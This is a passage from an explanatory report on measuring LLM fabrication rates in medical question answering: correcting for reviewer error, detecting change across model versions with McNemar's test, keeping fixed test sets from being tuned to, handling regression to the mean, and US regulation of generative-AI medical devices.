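None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of fabrications and wrongly reject 1% of sound answers. At a true rate of 5%, they would measure 0.85 × 5% + 0.01 × 95%, or 5.2%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. At a true rate of 1%, they would measure 1.8%, almost double the true rate. Reviewers' false alarms therefore distort the measured rate most in topics where fabrication is rarest. They matter especially among unflagged answers, where one wrong verdict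 can count as 30 fabrications.

The team can estimate reviewers' sensitivity from planted fabrications and their specificity from answers that a panel has thoroughly checked. It can then apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the human rate. For the 5.2% above, (0.052 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) gives 5%. As before, a small error in specificity would change the result a great deal. Planted fabrications may also be easier to spot than real ones.

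Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when no test for a disease is perfectly accurate, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers methods for that situation. Such methods often combine several imperfect tests and assume that their errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for a hallucination map, because the detector and the reviewers may both miss a plausible invented trial.

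## How long does a map stay valid, and what can it be used for?

A hallucination map stays valid until the system or the medical evidence changes. Either change can alter the fabrication rates, so the team has to measure them again. If only the mix of users' questions changes, the team can keep the rates for each category and recalculate the overall rate using each category's new share of questions.

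### Three kinds of change

The system changes when a developer installs a new model, rewrites the instructions or replaces the documents the system searches. Medicine changes when a new drug arrives or a professional body revises a guideline. Users' questions change when, for example, a hospital opens a children's ward and its doctors ask more about children's doses.

The table returns to the hypothetical system with two topics. Each cell gives the topic's traffic share and then its fabrication rate.

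| | Topic A | Topic B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 90%, 2% | 10%, 15% | 3.3% |
| Users ask more about B | 75%, 2% | 25%, 15% | 5.25% |
| New model | 90%, 4% | 10%, 6% | 4.2% |

When users ask more about B, the team can calculate the new overall rate using only the old rates and a count of recent questions: 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 15% = 5.25%. But nobody could have worked out the new model's rates of 4% and 6% from the old map.

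New weights work only if the questions within each topic are still similar to those in the original sample. If the extra questions on B concern a newly approved drug, the 15% rate may not apply to them. The overall rate also becomes slightly less precise. With the earlier sample of 300 questions on A and 200 on B, its margin of error grows from ±1.5 to ±1.7 points because B's rate, which is less certain, now has more weight.

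A revised guideline can make a previously supported answer outdated. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the European Association of Urology. In its 2024 guideline, the association advised doctors to consider the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. It removed that advice from the 2025 edition after the drug's American approval for urothelial cancer, which affects the lining of the urinary tract, was withdrawn. If the system hasn't changed, reviewers can recheck only its stored answers on the affected topics against the new edition.

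Adding the new guideline to the system's documents changes the system too, and the result is hard to predict. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions where the medical consensus had changed, and all eight relied on outdated knowledge. But in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, web search raised the accuracy of all ten models to between 84% and 95%.

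But a model with the right document may still apply it incompletely. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully applied the revision in only 77.9%.

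Many of the failures were omissions, such as leaving out a condition on who should receive a treatment, so these figures don't measure fabrication. Supplying the old recommendation may also have made the task harder than it would be for a system whose developer had deleted the old edition.

### Do new versions perform differently?

Some medical tests show little change between model versions. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) gave successive versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT the same 600 questions from China's 2024 medical licensing examination. DeepSeek scored 92.0% with R1 and 91.0% with V3.2, while ChatGPT scored 87.2% with 4o and 89.3% with 5.2. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, either overall or in any of the examination's four units.

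The results by unit are weak evidence of stability because each unit had only 150 questions. A comparison of this size would detect a drop in one unit's accuracy from 90% to 80% only about 70% of the time.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared small open models with their successors. Average accuracy rose with every update, but the new versions missed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, the older models solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those.

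*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports a retest of chatbots on 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and cancer. Between April 2024 and March 2025, Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Here too, some changes brought the answers closer to guidelines and others moved them further away.

A system may change very little over a week. *AI in respiratory care* asked six models the same questions on seven consecutive days and found no significant change in any of them.

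A hospital may not know that its system has changed. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) points out that vendors can update a model without their customers knowing. A service might also start sending some questions to a cheaper model, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that "mini" models gave riskier health advice than the full versions. A small daily test may help reveal such changes. *GardenBench* (2026) recorded a slight dip in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. That change may have caused the dip, but a dip this slight could also be chance.

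### A schedule for new measurements

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Every month | Recalculate the overall rate with current traffic shares |
| At each system update | Rerun a fixed set of questions on the new version |
| When a guideline or drug label changes | Update the reference standard and judge the affected topics again |
| Every quarter | Draw fresh questions from recent logs and estimate the current rates |

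The fixed set is best for detecting change, because both versions of the system answer the same questions. The fresh questions show how often the system fabricates in current use. The team should record the exact release each time, not just the product name. Zhang (2026) notes in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" covered several releases that behaved differently.

The detector and the reviewers' rules should stay the same between rounds. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer models that judge search results lost some of their predecessors' abilities. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of these losses was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with a rubric-based prompt. A team that has to replace its detector should therefore run the old and new ones on the same stored answers, so it doesn't mistake a stricter detector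 for a worse system.

### Deciding that a topic has worsened

McNemar's test is a simple way to compare two versions of a system on a fixed set of questions, because it uses only the questions on which their results differ. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* used it to test whether adding drug information reduced a system's hallucinations. Of the 213 prescriptions the system reviewed, hallucinations affected 42 without the added information and ten with it.

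| | No hallucination after | Hallucination after |
|---|---|---|
| **No hallucination before** | 170 | 1 |
| **Hallucination before** | 33 | 9 |

The 34 prescriptions whose result changed split 33 to one between better and worse. If the repair had no effect, they should have split about evenly. The test statistic is (|33 − 1| − 1)² / (33 + 1), or 28.3, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

Some answers will change even without an update, because models produce text partly at random. Two identical runs of one model in *AusClinBench* agreed on 276 of 284 results. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so McNemar's test allows for them.

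Within a single topic, the numbers are usually much smaller. Suppose an update adds fabrications to seven answers on a topic and removes them from one other answer on that topic. If changes in either direction were equally likely, there would be a 3.5% chance that at least seven of the eight changes would be added fabrications. That would be significant if only one topic were tested, but probably not after correcting for tests of 20 topics.

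A practical rule has two steps:

1. If the p-value for a topic is below 0.05 on the fixed set, draw 200 or more fresh questions on that topic and put them to both versions.
2. Declare that the topic has worsened only if the fresh questions also show a significant increase, after correcting for the number of topics retested.

If the old version is no longer available, the team has to compare separate samples from before and after the update. With 456 questions in each sample, the team would detect a rise in the hallucination rate from 5% to 10% about 82% of the time.

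### Why a fixed set loses value

Developers may correct the failures found with a fixed set of questions without reducing fabrication on other questions. Suppose 30 of 200 answers contain a fabrication, and the developer writes an instruction to prevent each one. The rate on the fixed set could fall from 15% to nearly zero while the rate on new questions stays close to 15%. Published tests are especially vulnerable to this, and Pan and colleagues argue that well-known medical benchmarks become targets for tuning.

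Questions can also enter a model's training data, which lets the model learn the answers. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly ten points lower on later cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found lower scores on later cases for 32 of 38 models, though the largest drop was about four points. It attributed the drops partly to leaked questions and partly to outdated medical knowledge. These two causes are hard to separate because both affect recent cases.

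*Test of Time* (2025) found no general decline in scores after the training cutoff on physics questions that a language model had written from research papers. Whether scores drop on new cases therefore depends partly on how researchers build the test, and a stable score doesn't prove the questions never leaked.

A team can protect its fixed set of questions by hiding them from the people who repair the system and replacing perhaps a quarter of them every three months. If the hallucination rate falls on the fixed set but not on fresh questions, the team should replace the whole set.

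### Why the worst topics improve without repair

The topics with the highest measured rates in one round tend to have lower measured rates in the next, even if nobody changes the system. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because a topic can rank worst when its true rate is high, when its sample happens to contain more fabrications than usual, or both, and a new sample is unlikely to contain as many extra fabrications by chance.

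Suppose 20 topics all have a true fabrication rate of 5%, and reviewers check 100 answers on each. On average, the topic with the highest measured rate will show about 9%, but its expected rate in the next round is still 5%. A developer who rewrote the instructions for that topic between rounds might believe the change had nearly halved the rate.

The effect is smaller when topics really differ. In the mental health study by Ni and colleagues, the measured rate for medication was 10.9%, and partial pooling reduced it to 9.4%. The pooled figure is the better guess for another round with the same model. Very low rates tend to move up for the same reason.

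Rankings based on small samples are especially likely to change. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* ranked ten neurocritical care topics using 30 citations each. Three topics tied for the highest hallucination rate, at 73.3%, and the lowest rate was 36.7%. Some of that gap may be real, but the three worst topics would probably have lower rates if each were tested on another 30 citations.

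As with suspicious cells, the team can guard against this error by publishing the worst topics' rates from a second sample of questions. To test a repair, it should put the new questions to both the old and the repaired version. If both versions fabricate in 5% of answers, the repair had no visible effect, regardless of the first round's results.

### Using the map

A developer can warn users about weak topics, but a warning may have little effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A warning should at least be specific. "About one in seven answers on this topic contained an invented claim" gives a doctor a reason to check, while a general warning on every answer is easy to ignore.

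Refusing to answer is safer but loses sound answers, so it makes most sense where the likely harm is severe and users have another source of help. Routing the question to that source is usually better. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how a hospital group in Taiwan did this while developing a system for nurses' handover notes. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened its instructions and required nurses to check each note, but still judged the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

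Routing by topic also depends on recognising the topic before the system answers. In the original two-topic example, suppose software recognises 80% of questions on B and mistakes 5% of questions on A for B. It would send 12.5 of every 100 questions to a pharmacist, 4.5 of them by mistake. If the pharmacist answers correctly, fabricated answers would fall from 3.3 to about 2.0 per 100 questions. At 10,000 questions a month, the pharmacist would have 1,250 to answer, so the hospital would need to check that it has enough staff.

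Reviewers can also use the map to focus routine checks on topics where they will find more fabrications. Some checks should still go to the safer topics, because otherwise nobody will notice if the fabrication rate there rises.

A developer choosing what to fix needs to know which question types produce hallucinations, as well as which topics. In the prescription study, the 42 hallucinations before the repair were 19 wrong doses, 16 invented drug interactions and seven false indications. Eight of the ten that remained after it were interaction errors, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. The next repair should therefore address drug combinations.

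### Published monitoring and regulation

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in monitoring of real health conversations, the share of responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. It does not break this figure down by topic or give the starting rate, without which the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The figure counts automatic flags rather than confirmed errors. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had not published its results for outside review.

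*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool in African primary care. Clinicians found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of those 50, the tool had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. Knowing the kind of error helps a developer choose a fix, but the review was done only once and didn't group errors by medical topic.

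In the United States, regulators are still deciding what monitoring to require for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper that creates no new duties but describes several ways to monitor devices after release, in proportion to their risk. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product.

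The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Regular measurement would then matter more, since some failures would first appear in use. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that formal guidance should follow and that some clinical decision support software does not count as a medical device. Device rules may therefore never cover some question-answering systems.

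A hospital can set its own requirements in the contract. It should ask the vendor for notice of every change to the model, instructions or documents, and for access to the old version for long enough to run both versions on the same questions.
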